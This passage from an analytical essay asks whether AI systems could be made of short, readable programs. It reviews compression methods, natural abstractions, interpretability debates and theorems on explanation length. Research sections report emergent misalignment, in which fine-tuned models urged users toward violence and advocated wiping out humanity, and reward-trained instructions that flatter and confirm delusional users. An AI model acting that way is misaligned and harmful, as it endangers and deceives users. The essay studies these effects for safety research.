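Several experiments in 2026 measured the same effect with a trained model in the place of the human reader. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA, which keeps a model's weights fixed and adds a small correction to them. A weight matrix W becomes

W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ) Vᵀ

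where U, Σ and V come from W itself and the matrices P are random but fixed in advance. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, which many layers can share. With 13 coefficients, which occupy 26 bytes, a language model of 7.6 billion parameters improved from 76% to 91% on grade-school maths problems.

That headline gain may be overstated, because the paper also cites another study's score of 88.2% for the same model before training, which would make the gain less than four percentage points. The results on harder problems are more impressive. Training 13 coefficients raised average accuracy on six sets of maths problems from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it only to 55.2%. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and had to change only its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Larger models needed smaller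 corrections, which supports this explanation. But the tests covered only mathematics, the method worked much less well without reinforcement learning, and a second family of models responded less.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers a way to measure, in bits, whether training has brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. The method adds up the cost of encoding the training data step by step while the model learns, then subtracts the cost of encoding the same data with the finished model. The difference is how much information the model has absorbed from the data.

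*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* counts the length of the whole program that adapts a model to a task, excluding standard Python libraries. On some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions, programs of 151 kilobytes were enough to get strong performance from models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Models that had only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best performance, and further training reduced that length enormously. So a model's weights can contain the information for a task even when extracting it takes a long program.

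A short addition to a model can support a guarantee about its accuracy, even if nobody has examined how the model works. There are at most 2ᶜ different additions of C bits. If C is much smaller than the number of training questions, it is unlikely that any of these additions would do well on the questions by luck alone. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this reasoning in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* to derive lower limits, at 95% confidence, on a model's accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The limits were within 6 to 11 percentage points of the measured accuracy. Their TinyLoRA additions kept 84–97% of the performance of ordinary ones and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. The guarantee covers only new questions of the same kind as the training questions, and it does not explain how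 the model answers them.

A short change can also have wide side effects. Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, trained 256 parameters to make a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model carry objects higher. On the two simulated training tasks, the robot carried a bowl at least 12 centimetres higher and still succeeded 92% of the time. On eight other tasks, its success rate fell from 96% to 24%. A different update of the same size, applied at 60% strength, raised the carrying height by about three centimetres, and the success rate on the other tasks was 93%. In a program built on Parnas's principle, an engineer could change the carrying height in one module without affecting the other tasks. The 256 numbers completely specify the change to the robot, but nobody could have predicted the failures by reading them.

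### Whether people and machines share abstractions

The 13 coefficients are a short description for the model but mean nothing to a person. A description that is short given a network's weights may be very long given a human brain, unless the network and the brain divide up the world in similar ways. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis implies that they often will. It combines three claims: that most physical systems have compact summaries containing all the information relevant to things far away, that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries, and that ordinary human concepts are among them.

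Wentworth illustrates the idea with a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so after a short time the best available predictions depend only on the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which collisions don't change. For a litre of air, these three numbers replace a list of the positions and speeds of more than 10²² molecules. The reduction comes from the physics of the gas, so it is the same for a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

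A theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) supports part of this argument. It concerns two agents that make the same predictions about their surroundings but explain them with different hidden variables. One agent can be sure of translating a variable into the other's variables if it is a natural latent, which means roughly that several separate parts of the system each reveal its value, and that it accounts for whatever those parts have in common. Without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation. A person and a vision network meet the assumption of identical predictions only approximately, since they make different mistakes.

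The programme is still at an early stage. In an update, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold so far and says the search for the next one is wide open. The theory identifies what information a good summary carries, but is much less help in working out how to represent that information or what laws connect one summary with another. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an undated survey page, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work in the area. A commenter on the update doubts that concepts such as love and humour would come naturally to a mind built differently from ours.

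If the hypothesis is right, these programs would be easier to understand, because the parts of a well-trained network would tend to correspond to things that people have words for. It gives much less reason to expect a short program. Abstraction lets a description of a balloon leave out the molecules of its rubber, but vision and language programs already leave those out. They have to store what a balloon looks like and which song it appears in, and these facts are already part of the abstract description.

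### Five million lines of Python

Two AI safety researchers have disagreed about how much easier an AI made of ordinary code would be to understand. In *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Johannes Mayer proposed that people design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training grow them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the algorithms of the brain, replied that the project is hopelessly impractical if programmers have to type in facts such as "tires are black", and that if a learning algorithm collects the facts instead, it will produce a giant data structure full of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36".

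Mayer thought that even this would be an advance on today's networks, whose internal structures people don't understand. He agreed that a model of the world is unreadable by default because of its size, but hoped to design the learning algorithm to produce clearer structures, much as programmers make code easier to follow by avoiding the "goto" command. He also argued that it is easier to prove things about code than about networks, and that automatic transformations could make code easier to understand without changing what it does. His example was modular arithmetic, the kind used on a clock face. A neural network does it with Fourier transforms, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and even a clean Python version of that method is harder to understand than the obvious Python program.

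Byrnes objected that the obvious program for modular arithmetic has no unlabelled parameters, whereas any program for a real-world task will have many. He proposed a more realistic comparison, between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one made of five million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He conceded that the Python is less inscrutable, but said "it's not a huge difference". A person reading 200 lines an hour would need more than twelve working years to read it all.

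He referred Mayer to Wentworth's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. Textbook models in logic and probability look transparent, with a handful of nodes called "rain", "sprinkler" and "wet pavement". Wentworth argued that this transparency comes mostly from the labels and little from the mathematics, so a neural network with equally helpful labels would look transparent too. Mayer replied that the essay contained only true statements but implied a conclusion that was "totally wrong".

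Wentworth is right about the labels, since a word like "rain" points to knowledge that the reader already has. But missing labels are much easier to work out in some structures than in others. Anyone who reads modular arithmetic in Python with meaningless variable names can rename the variables in a minute. Byrnes's five million lines might be like that on a larger scale if they consisted of small functions with narrow interfaces. Suppose a person could test each function separately and name each of its variables in ten minutes. A hundred people, or coding agents whose work they checked, could then name all million variables in under a year. But if every function depended on thousands of others, or if the variables stood for nothing that people have words for, the naming might never succeed. Byrnes's comparison gives the number of lines and names but not how the functions interact, which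 matters more.

Mayer's point about proofs holds for properties defined within the program. An engineer might prove that no recogniser alters another's score, or that a simplified version gives the same output as the original on every input. Byrnes answered that nobody can prove what an AI will do in the real world, because the proof system doesn't contain the real world. Proving that a car always stops for pedestrians, for example, would first require a formal definition of a pedestrian, and recognition tasks lack such definitions.

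Simplifying transformations can remove repetition and untangle control flow, but they can't make a program shorter than the shortest one with the same behaviour. Mayer guessed that some interpretable image classifiers would need at most hundreds of lines, while acknowledging that they performed worse than networks. Byrnes called the figure "certainly wrong" for human-level vision, because people recognise tens of thousands of categories. A 500-line program that recognised 30,000 categories would have to cover an average of sixty categories per line. It could do this only with a large data file, which would count towards its length.

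## Reading the learning procedure or only the parts that matter

Some researchers accept that a program for seeing or talking must hold a great deal of learned content, but think people can understand the program well enough without reading most of that content. They disagree about what to read. Some would read the learning procedure that produced the content, some would read the system's goals and skip its knowledge of the world, and others would consult the content a passage at a time with an AI's help.

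### A hundred lines and a genome

Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies an architecture, a loss function that scores the network's errors, and a rule for adjusting the weights to lower that score. Students come to understand these parts in a course. The trained network's weights also give a complete description, but someone who has them can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog. The code is also more useful than the weights for making changes, because someone who understands it can alter the architecture or apply the method to another task.

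The hundred lines are short partly because of what they leave out. They call software libraries and read in a large collection of labelled photographs. Up to a small constant,

K(weights) ≤ L(procedure) + L(training data) + L(random choices)

and nearly all of the right-hand side is training data. Lillicrap and Kording say as much. One person could describe every picture and read out every label to another, they write, and the listener would still not grasp the whole. So this proposal moves the unreadable part from the weights to the data. That is some improvement, since anyone can understand a single photograph and nobody can understand a single weight.

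For brains, the counterpart of the hundred lines is whatever the genome specifies. Human DNA has about three billion letters, and each takes two bits because there are four kinds, so Lillicrap and Kording put an upper limit of 6 × 10⁹ bits on the innate part. This is a very loose limit on how much there would be to read. It equals 750 megabytes, or about 1,200 novels. That is six times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers, so the limit alone doesn't show that the innate part of a brain is shorter than the learned part.

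Lillicrap and Kording expect that the true figure is far lower, because DNA is hugely redundant and contains only about 20,000 genes, most of which presumably have nothing to do with the brain. The one or two per cent of the genome that codes for proteins would fill 12 to 25 novels, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how much information the rest conveys. A genome also needs a cell to read it, so its length, like that of the hundred lines, leaves out some of the machinery needed to use it.

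### The 2025 discussion of inscrutability

*Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?* (Byrnes, 2025) questions how much a readable procedure would achieve. Byrnes was puzzled by a 2022 remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who had always considered models such as GPT-3 inscrutable and seemed to have a clearer alternative in mind. As in his exchange with Mayer, Byrnes described a choice between typing in facts about tyres and letting a learning algorithm collect them. Typed-in facts would make the code too long to read, because even the colour of tyres has exceptions, such as black tyres that don't look black when they are muddy. A learning algorithm might be simple and legible, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too.

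Several people replied that some learning algorithms might produce more readable results than others. One imagined an algorithm that stores every concept in a known format and uses it in a known way, so that a person could understand how the system forms beliefs and chooses actions without reading its billion concepts. Another compared the problem with computer security, where engineers restrict how they build a program instead of trying to prove things about an arbitrary one afterwards. This commenter warned that a system built without restrictions might contain many puzzles like the Collatz conjecture, which remained unproved despite great effort. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1.

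A learning algorithm with these properties would be good to have, but nobody in the discussion produced one that also performed well. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Glass box learners want to be black box*, doubted that a short algorithm would help much with safety in any case. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence probably exists, but expects it to learn and modify itself until it looks like noise. A simple algorithm may also leave it unclear what the resulting system is trying to do. For example, a language model is first trained only to predict the next word (or piece of a word), and we can infer little from that about how it will behave when someone asks it for help.

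### Emergent misalignment as a test

An experiment published by Betley and colleagues in 2025 shows how far knowledge of a procedure can fall short. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training the finished model a little further on a small new dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes this dataset as 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated the eradication of humanity.

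Betley and colleagues also ran controls. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models did not turn malicious when trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the requests framed as educational. The runs differed in their data, so a person who read only the code that ran the training would have had no reason to expect different results. Betley and colleagues knew the data too, but Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley's team still discovered the effect by accident.

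Wang and colleagues suggest that the effect was surprising because people would describe the training task, such as "producing insecure code", in quite different words from the result, such as "being generally evil". The effect also occurs with training data other than code. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. They got similar results with bad advice on health, law and several other subjects. Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect, although it supplies only a score for each answer and no text to copy. Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the model already contained some representation of malicious behaviour, which training merely strengthened.

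A defender of reading the learning procedure could reasonably object that the experimenters had not read all of it. GPT-4o's weights were part of the procedure, and a full account would include the enormous body of text that produced them, so it would no longer be short. Lillicrap and Kording claimed only that learning rules are easier to understand than their results, not that anyone could foresee the results from the rules, and the experiment does not contradict that claim. But it is a strong reason not to rely on a well-understood learning procedure as a guarantee of good behaviour.

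Later work used the learned content to make the effect more predictable. Li and colleagues ran models before fine-tuning, recorded their internal activity on each of 822 test prompts, and measured how far it was from their average activity on the prompts in the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more evil answers to the prompts that had been closer. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect match. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues used the best-performing layer of each network and kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activity recorded before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be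 afterwards. Both methods require running the trained model, but not reading its weights.

Small details of the data matter as well. When Li and colleagues recast training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, while keeping their content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples had seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. Once the lengths matched, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. To predict a model's behaviour from its training recipe, someone would have had to know that response length mattered. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. Domingues and colleagues describe the question as open because the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, and nobody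 can yet test them against one another.

A person who reads only the learning procedure therefore cannot predict what the system will do. They can find out by running it, but only for the inputs they try.

### Reading the goals and skipping the world

One reply to Byrnes proposed dividing a system into a model of the world, which predicts outcomes, and a set of values, which ranks them. This follows AIXI, a theoretical agent that bases its predictions on all possible programs and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The commenter accepted that nobody could read a superhuman system's world model, since it would represent many things that people don't understand. The values, however, could be as short as the designers liked. If trained networks have this structure, researchers might be able to replace the learned values with readable ones.

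DeepMind's AlphaGo chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and using a neural network to judge positions. *Limits to legibility* explains that anyone can follow the search, because it is a sequence of board positions, but the network's judgement is like a feeling that draws on a huge number of earlier games. People could therefore have followed part of AlphaGo's reasoning, but not the most important part. Yet a spectator who can't explain any of its moves, and knows only that it plays to win, can still predict that it will beat an amateur.

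This prediction is reliable because the rules of Go define winning in a few lines that don't depend on anything the network has learned. Most goals outside games have no such definition. Suppose a gardening robot has the goal "keep the lawn healthy", and "healthy lawn" is one of a million concepts in its world model. Picking out one concept in a million takes only 20 bits, so the goal is very short *given the world model*. But the concept that training produced might track how green the ground looks rather than whether the grass is healthy. The line that states the goal would be the same in either case, so reading it wouldn't tell us whether the robot might dig up the grass and lay plastic turf.

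To rule this out, a reader would have to examine the concept and then the concepts it depends on. If each one depends on ten others that nothing else uses, there are a million concepts six steps down, which is the whole world model. If most concepts depend on a small shared set, the reader might need to examine only a few hundred. The objection that goals get their meaning from the unread part is therefore stronger when the reader has more concepts to examine. How much modularity could save depended on the same question about interfaces. The reader can also test the concept by showing the robot plastic turf, or a brown lawn that is still alive, but only if somebody thinks of those cases.

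Today's networks don't store their goals separately, so researchers have to search for the parts that matter. To find the parts behind emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a combination of features, few of which are active at once. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much each one's activity had risen after fine-tuning on bad advice, kept the top 1,000, and then strengthened or weakened each one to see whether the model's behaviour changed. Ten features controlled the misalignment most strongly, and Wang and colleagues interpreted them by looking at the texts that activated them most. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes indicated a problem before their ordinary tests detected one.

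This is an impressive reduction, since ten features are about one in 200,000. But Wang and colleagues started with models they knew misbehaved and measured activity on 44 questions likely to provoke bad answers, so the method could miss a fault that those questions didn't bring out. The result may also depend on the training data. Li and colleagues worked with directions, which are patterns of activity that researchers can add to a network or remove from it. In one open model, the direction for misalignment from bad medical advice closely resembled the one from bad financial advice, with an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. It had almost nothing in common with the direction from insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

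Partial reading can thus find the cause of a known problem and sometimes correct it. Unlike reading everything, it does not show that the unread part is free of other problems. It is partly a mathematical question whether any description of a part, or any approximate description of the whole, could show this.

### Looking things up in a very long text

Another way to avoid reading everything is to store the learned content as ordinary text and consult only the parts that are needed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a way to do this in *Learning the prior* (2020). The idea later became known as imitative generalization, and its standard illustration uses photographs of dogs.

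Suppose we have a set of photographs with the correct breeds attached, and in this set every husky is standing on snow. We want to label a second set, in which some huskies are on grass, and our labellers don't know the breeds. An ordinary network trained on the first set might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky", and it would then fail on grass. Imitative generalization works as follows:

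1. A person or program proposes a text Z of labelling instructions, such as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. People judge how plausible Z is, without reference to the labelled photographs.
3. People take Z as given and say how likely each possible label is for each photograph in the first set.
4. A search over many texts looks for the one with the highest score, which is log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z). Here Prior(Z) is the plausibility from step 2, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that people gave to the correct label y for photograph x.
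5. People use the winning text to label a random sample of the second set, and a network trained on their answers labels the rest.

The search needs too many judgements for people to make them all, so networks that imitate the people make most of them. The network in step 5 only has to deal with photographs like those it was trained on. People themselves decide how the lesson from snow applies to grass.

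The score is the two-part description length with the sign reversed, except that human plausibility replaces program length. If the wolf-like description and the snow rule fit the first set equally well, plausibility decides between them. If people think the snow rule is a thousand times less plausible, it loses by about ten bits. Ten photographs could be enough to cancel that margin if the snow rule made people certain of the right label and the description left them at even odds. The instructions therefore have to help people label photographs correctly as well as be plausible, and the look of a husky is hard to put into words.

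For harder tasks, Christiano imagined Z as a library of facts and methods too large for anyone to read in full. Two AI models would assume that everything in the library is true and debate what to predict in a given case, each quoting short passages to support its side. A human judge would read only those passages. Christiano also suggested that a network could generate the library on demand, and that the text could be organized as a tree, with each part expanding into slightly simpler parts.

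Debate could greatly reduce how much a person has to read. A person who read 250 words a minute without sleeping would need about 7,600 years to read a trillion words. In a tree where every part divides into two, a judge can reach any single word in 40 steps. But the judge has to choose the right branch at each step and relies on the debaters to identify it. In 2020 Christiano wrote that it was not yet known whether debate would work at all. Step 2 also becomes harder, because people would have to judge the joint plausibility of millions of claims, which may interact in complicated ways.

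Storing the content as text doesn't make it shorter. Christiano at first thought the text might be many orders of magnitude longer than the network that consults it. In a later comment he expected it to be roughly the size of a network's weights, since the weights are already a condensed version of the training data. He added that a text good enough to compete with a network might have to look a lot like the weights, and that the proposal might in some sense only restate the original problem. This is what we would expect from the argument from independent facts. A variant keeps the network and attaches notes to its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". People then have to check the notes, because a snow detector labelled "husky" would work just as well as a real husky detector on the first set of photographs.

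The reader also has to trust the AI helpers. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* raises a similar objection to tools that translate a network's activity into sentences. The translating model can describe thoughts that the network never had, and nobody can trace a sentence back to the activity that produced it.

Imitative generalization is still largely untested. *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that much remained to be worked out. The nearest experiment, in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, had a different purpose. Caleb Biddulph and colleagues wanted to see what a language model learns when its training rewards bad behaviour. They kept the model's weights fixed and had a second model repeatedly rewrite the first one's instructions to earn more reward, so whatever the system learned had to appear in those instructions.

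In one of their three settings, simulated users described delusions, and the reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically. The resulting instructions stated the whole strategy, which was to check the user's history, contradict sceptical users and confirm the beliefs of trusting ones. Models that learned the same task through reinforcement learning very rarely mentioned sorting users this way in their written reasoning. When Biddulph and colleagues removed the objectionable instructions, the bad behaviour decreased and the models generally did better at what people wanted. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, perhaps because some strategies are hard to express in words.

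The instructions fit on a page or two only because the model that follows them has billions of weights, which nobody read. Those weights also affect what the instructions do. In some cases, for example, the clean-up left in a line telling the model to use jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance". The line reads like advice about style, but it tended to make the model confirm users' delusions.

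## What the theorems prove

The counting argument shows that labels assigned to pictures at random almost never have a short program, but people don't label pictures at random. Proving that vision or language has no short program would require a theorem about those tasks, or about any system that does well in a world like ours. Several recent papers come close to such a theorem.

### Predictors that learn every sequence

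Legg studied programs that read an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each symbol before it appears. Such a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n, even if it has unlimited time and data.

The proof takes a predictor and constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. Each symbol is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier ones. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity greater than n, so the predictor's own complexity is at least about n.

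This bound is nearly exact. Legg also described a predictor of about n + 2 log n bits that succeeds. It stores how many programs of up to n bits print endless sequences. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough symbols, then predicts the next symbol of one that has matched the data so far. The lower bound still holds when the predictor has limited time for each symbol, because reversing a guess takes almost no computation. It also holds for predictors that give probabilities, because the sequence can always continue with the less likely symbol.

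The theorem concerns predictors that can learn *all* sequences up to some complexity, including those constructed to defeat them. People who write English are not trying to defeat a particular program. A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences, such as Legg's example of a random string followed by endless zeros. A short program that looks for repetition can learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a billion random bits, because it can copy the block as it reads. The theorem therefore constrains the predictor's length before it has seen any data. For today's networks, that is the length of the learning procedure, which is short, and not the length of the learned content.

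Legg proved that for every n there are sequences that only predictors of complexity about n can learn. Such a predictor must contain information that it could not get from any amount of observation. But networks with short training programs learn a great deal about text by training on it, so text seems unlikely to consist mostly of such sequences.

### Explanations simpler than the model

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) defines an explanation of a model as a simpler function that approximates it. Rao proves that if the explanation is simpler than the model by more than a fixed constant, their outputs must differ on at least one input. If their outputs matched on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

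This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definition of complexity. Complexity here means the length of the shortest program with the model's behaviour, which may be far smaller than the file of weights. The single disagreement may also be on a picture of random static that nobody will ever show the model.

Rao also claims that a simpler explanation must have an average error above zero, where the average weights each input by how often it occurs. The proof seems to fail when some inputs never occur. Suppose a network recognises cats in photographs and also answers "yes" or "no", with no pattern, to a million particular pictures of static. Its answers to the static take about a million bits to describe. If the static never turns up in use, an explanation that always gives "no" for it can be about a million bits shorter and still have an average error of zero. Rao argues that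 adding the missing answers to this explanation would describe the model in fewer bits than its shortest possible description. But adding them takes about a million bits, as many as the explanation saved, so there is no contradiction. When every input has some chance of occurring, the claim holds for discrete inputs, but the average error might still be one in a trillion.

A third result concerns random functions, which assign "yes" or "no" to each string of n bits by coin flip. Rao claims that any explanation noticeably shorter than the full table of 2ⁿ answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. The proof adds up the chances that each short program does better than this. The sum is small only for programs of up to about 0.18 × 2ⁿ bits. The claim is false for much longer programs, because a standard result on lossy compression shows that about 0.19 × 2ⁿ bits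 are enough to get three quarters of the answers right.

The corrected figures show how much a tolerance for error can shorten a program when there is no pattern. For n = 20, the table has 1,048,576 answers. A program that may be wrong on a quarter of them needs about 198,000 bits, less than a fifth of the table, but one that may be wrong on only 2% needs about 900,000 bits. Tolerating as many mistakes as a person makes therefore saves little if the facts are independent and come up equally often.

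Rao also concludes that, for functions that change smoothly with their inputs, the length of an explanation must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Rao's construction gives only an upper bound on that length, so it doesn't show that functions of images, which have millions of pixels, need long programs. It divides the space of possible images into small boxes and stores one value for each. For a grey image of 100 pixels, with ten levels of brightness per pixel, there are 10¹⁰⁰ boxes. Yet the average brightness of an image also changes smoothly, and a one-line program computes it for any number of pixels. Average brightness is also a counterexample to Rao's lower bound, which, even if it were right, would make the length grow only in proportion to the number of pixels.

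### Counting the whole explanation

Short explanations often rely on components that their stated length leaves out. *Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain* (2026) considers explanations that have to work alone, so that someone could run them on inputs and check them without the original model. The paper proves that any such explanation, if exact, can be turned into a program that reproduces the model's recorded behaviour. Apart from a fixed overhead, the explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does this.

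An explanation's length must include everything needed to apply and check it. Suppose someone explains a network by the rule "answer 'husky' if the dog looks like a wolf". Applying this rule to a photograph also requires a decoder that works out from the pixels whether the dog looks like a wolf. Another explanation might use a different simple rule for each kind of picture, which requires a selector to decide which kind a picture is. In vision, the decoder or selector might be nearly as hard to write as the original recogniser. When the paper's experiments restored such omitted parts, the explanations of a variety of models became much larger.

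An explanation that is wrong on some inputs can be made exact by adding a list of corrections. Suppose a rule disagrees with a network on 2% of a million photographs. Identifying the 20,000 exceptions takes about 141,000 bits, and giving the network's label for each, out of 1,000 possible labels, takes about 200,000 more. The full list is about 43 kilobytes, or roughly 25 pages of text. Approximate explanations can therefore save many bits when the disagreements are few, provided that the rule and its decoder together are short.

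This theorem can't show that the shortest program is long, because it only compares the explanation with that program. It applies to a finite record of inputs and outputs, so a table of the outputs limits how long the shortest program can be. For a million photographs and 1,000 possible labels, that table takes only one or two megabytes.

### A bound on performance and explanation together

A theorem published in May 2026 connects the length of an explanation with how well the model performs. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider a model that assigns a probability Q(y | x) to each possible output y for an input x. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate these probabilities to any desired precision. If |e| is the length of the explanation in bits, then for every input and output,

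log₂(1/Q(y | x)) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ K(y | x) − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The first term, the logarithm of the perplexity, is the cost in bits of encoding the output, and it is small for a model that performs well. The same inequality holds on average over all the inputs and outputs in the model's environment.

The proof builds a program that prints y when given x. The program contains the explanation, which it uses to compute the model's probabilities, and a code that identifies y. A standard coding method makes this code about log₂(1/Q(y | x)) bits long. No program that prints y from x can be shorter than K(y | x), so the inequality follows. Suzuki and Wang conclude that four things can't all hold at once: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. They treat shortness as necessary but not sufficient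 for an explanation to be interpretable.

For image classification, the inequality sets almost no minimum length for an explanation. If there are 1,000 classes, a program can print any label by storing its number, which takes about ten bits. K(y | x) is therefore never more than ten bits plus a constant, however hard the picture is to recognise. A perfect classifier would need an explanation of at least ten bits or so, which is one or two characters, and subtracting c could remove even that requirement. The theorem does not rule out a one-page program that recognises everything people can.

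Longer outputs raise the bound, but not by much. A 1,000-word chatbot reply has about 6,000 characters. An ordinary file compressor might reduce it to 18,000 bits, and a good language model might encode it in only 6,000. Ignoring the decompressor's length, the minimum explanation length required by the inequality is then at most 12,000 bits, which is less than a page. In general, the required length can't exceed the length of a single output by more than a constant.

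Treating many answers as a single output gives a larger bound only if no short program produces them all. Let x be a million photographs and y the list of their labels, which takes up to ten million bits, or about as much text as two novels. K(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the labels from the photographs. If it were close to ten million bits, any faithful explanation of a good classifier would have to be about that long. If a one-page program could label the photographs, the bound would be only about a page. Whether such a short program exists is the question we started with. For a million chess positions and their best moves, K(y | x) is tiny, because the minimax program can compute all the moves given enough time.

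Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the complexity of the environment is a hypothesis. They support it with the history of text generation, which worked poorly until large language models arrived, and they expect AI development to provide further evidence. Marr warned against this kind of inference from failed searches. They also leave approximate explanations and limits on running time for future work.

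Their appendix explains why they chose a complexity measure other than entropy, which would be simpler. Entropy is the average number of bits by which an output remains unpredictable to someone who knows the true probabilities. No model's average log perplexity can be lower than the entropy, so an inequality with entropy on the right would hold even if the explanation had zero length. The inequality requires a long explanation when the correct output is both predictable and complex, as when a model must recite one particular string of a million random digits. Variation in how people phrase their replies makes the replies less predictable but does not require a long explanation.

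Another result in the appendix shows that a nearly optimal predictor may be short even if an exact account of the world is extremely long. Suzuki and Wang start with a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another whose name is a very long random string. An exact description of the new probabilities has to contain that string, so it can be as complex as we like. But the original simple model predicts almost as well, because the change rarely matters. To argue that a good model of a complex world must be complex, one therefore has to show that the outcomes a shorter program leaves out matter often enough, in total, to affect its performance.

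### When accuracy requires memorising

Two theorems about learning from examples address this condition. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman considered data that fall into many small groups, such as rare breeds or odd camera angles, where knowing the label for one group doesn't help with the others. When the groups' frequencies have a long tail, many groups appear only once in the training data. The learner can't tell whether such an example is an outlier that will never recur or belongs to a group that will keep appearing.

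Feldman proved that a learner that doesn't fit these single examples will make more errors than necessary, and calculated how many more. Each one it gets wrong raises its error rate by the expected future frequency of a group that has appeared once. Suppose 200,000 of a million training examples are the only ones from their groups, and each of these groups supplies an average of one in two million future cases. A learner that gets all 200,000 wrong will have an error rate ten percentage points higher than necessary.

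Storing 200,000 labels from a list of 1,000 takes only about 250 kilobytes. But *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Gavin Brown, Mark Bun, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) shows that for some problems, an accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of the examples themselves. In one such problem, the members of each group share certain features, and their other features vary at random. A learner that has seen only one member can't tell which features are shared, so it has to keep almost all of them to recognise the next member. With n examples of d bits each, the trained model must contain a number of bits proportional to n × d, whatever the training method or kind of model.

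These theorems give mathematical support to the argument from independent facts by showing that rare cases can matter enough to require storage. But they assume that the groups are unrelated and have a long tail, which has to be tested empirically for real photographs and sentences. They also concern what a learner must store when it knows only its examples. Someone who already knew which features each group shared could write a shorter program that left out the irrelevant details. The size of a trained model may therefore reflect the learner's ignorance as well as the complexity of the task.

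### Why a direct proof is out of reach

All these results are about broad classes of functions or depend on an assumption about complexity. None proves that the shortest program for any particular task is long. Gregory Chaitin found a general obstacle to such proofs in the 1970s. For any consistent set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, there is a number L such that no proof from those axioms shows that any particular string has a complexity above L.

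The reasoning resembles the proof that no program can compute K(x). If the axioms could prove, for some very large L, that a particular string has complexity above L, then a program much shorter than L bits could search all possible proofs until it found one of this kind, and print the string x it was about. But x would then have complexity below L, so the axioms would have proved something false.

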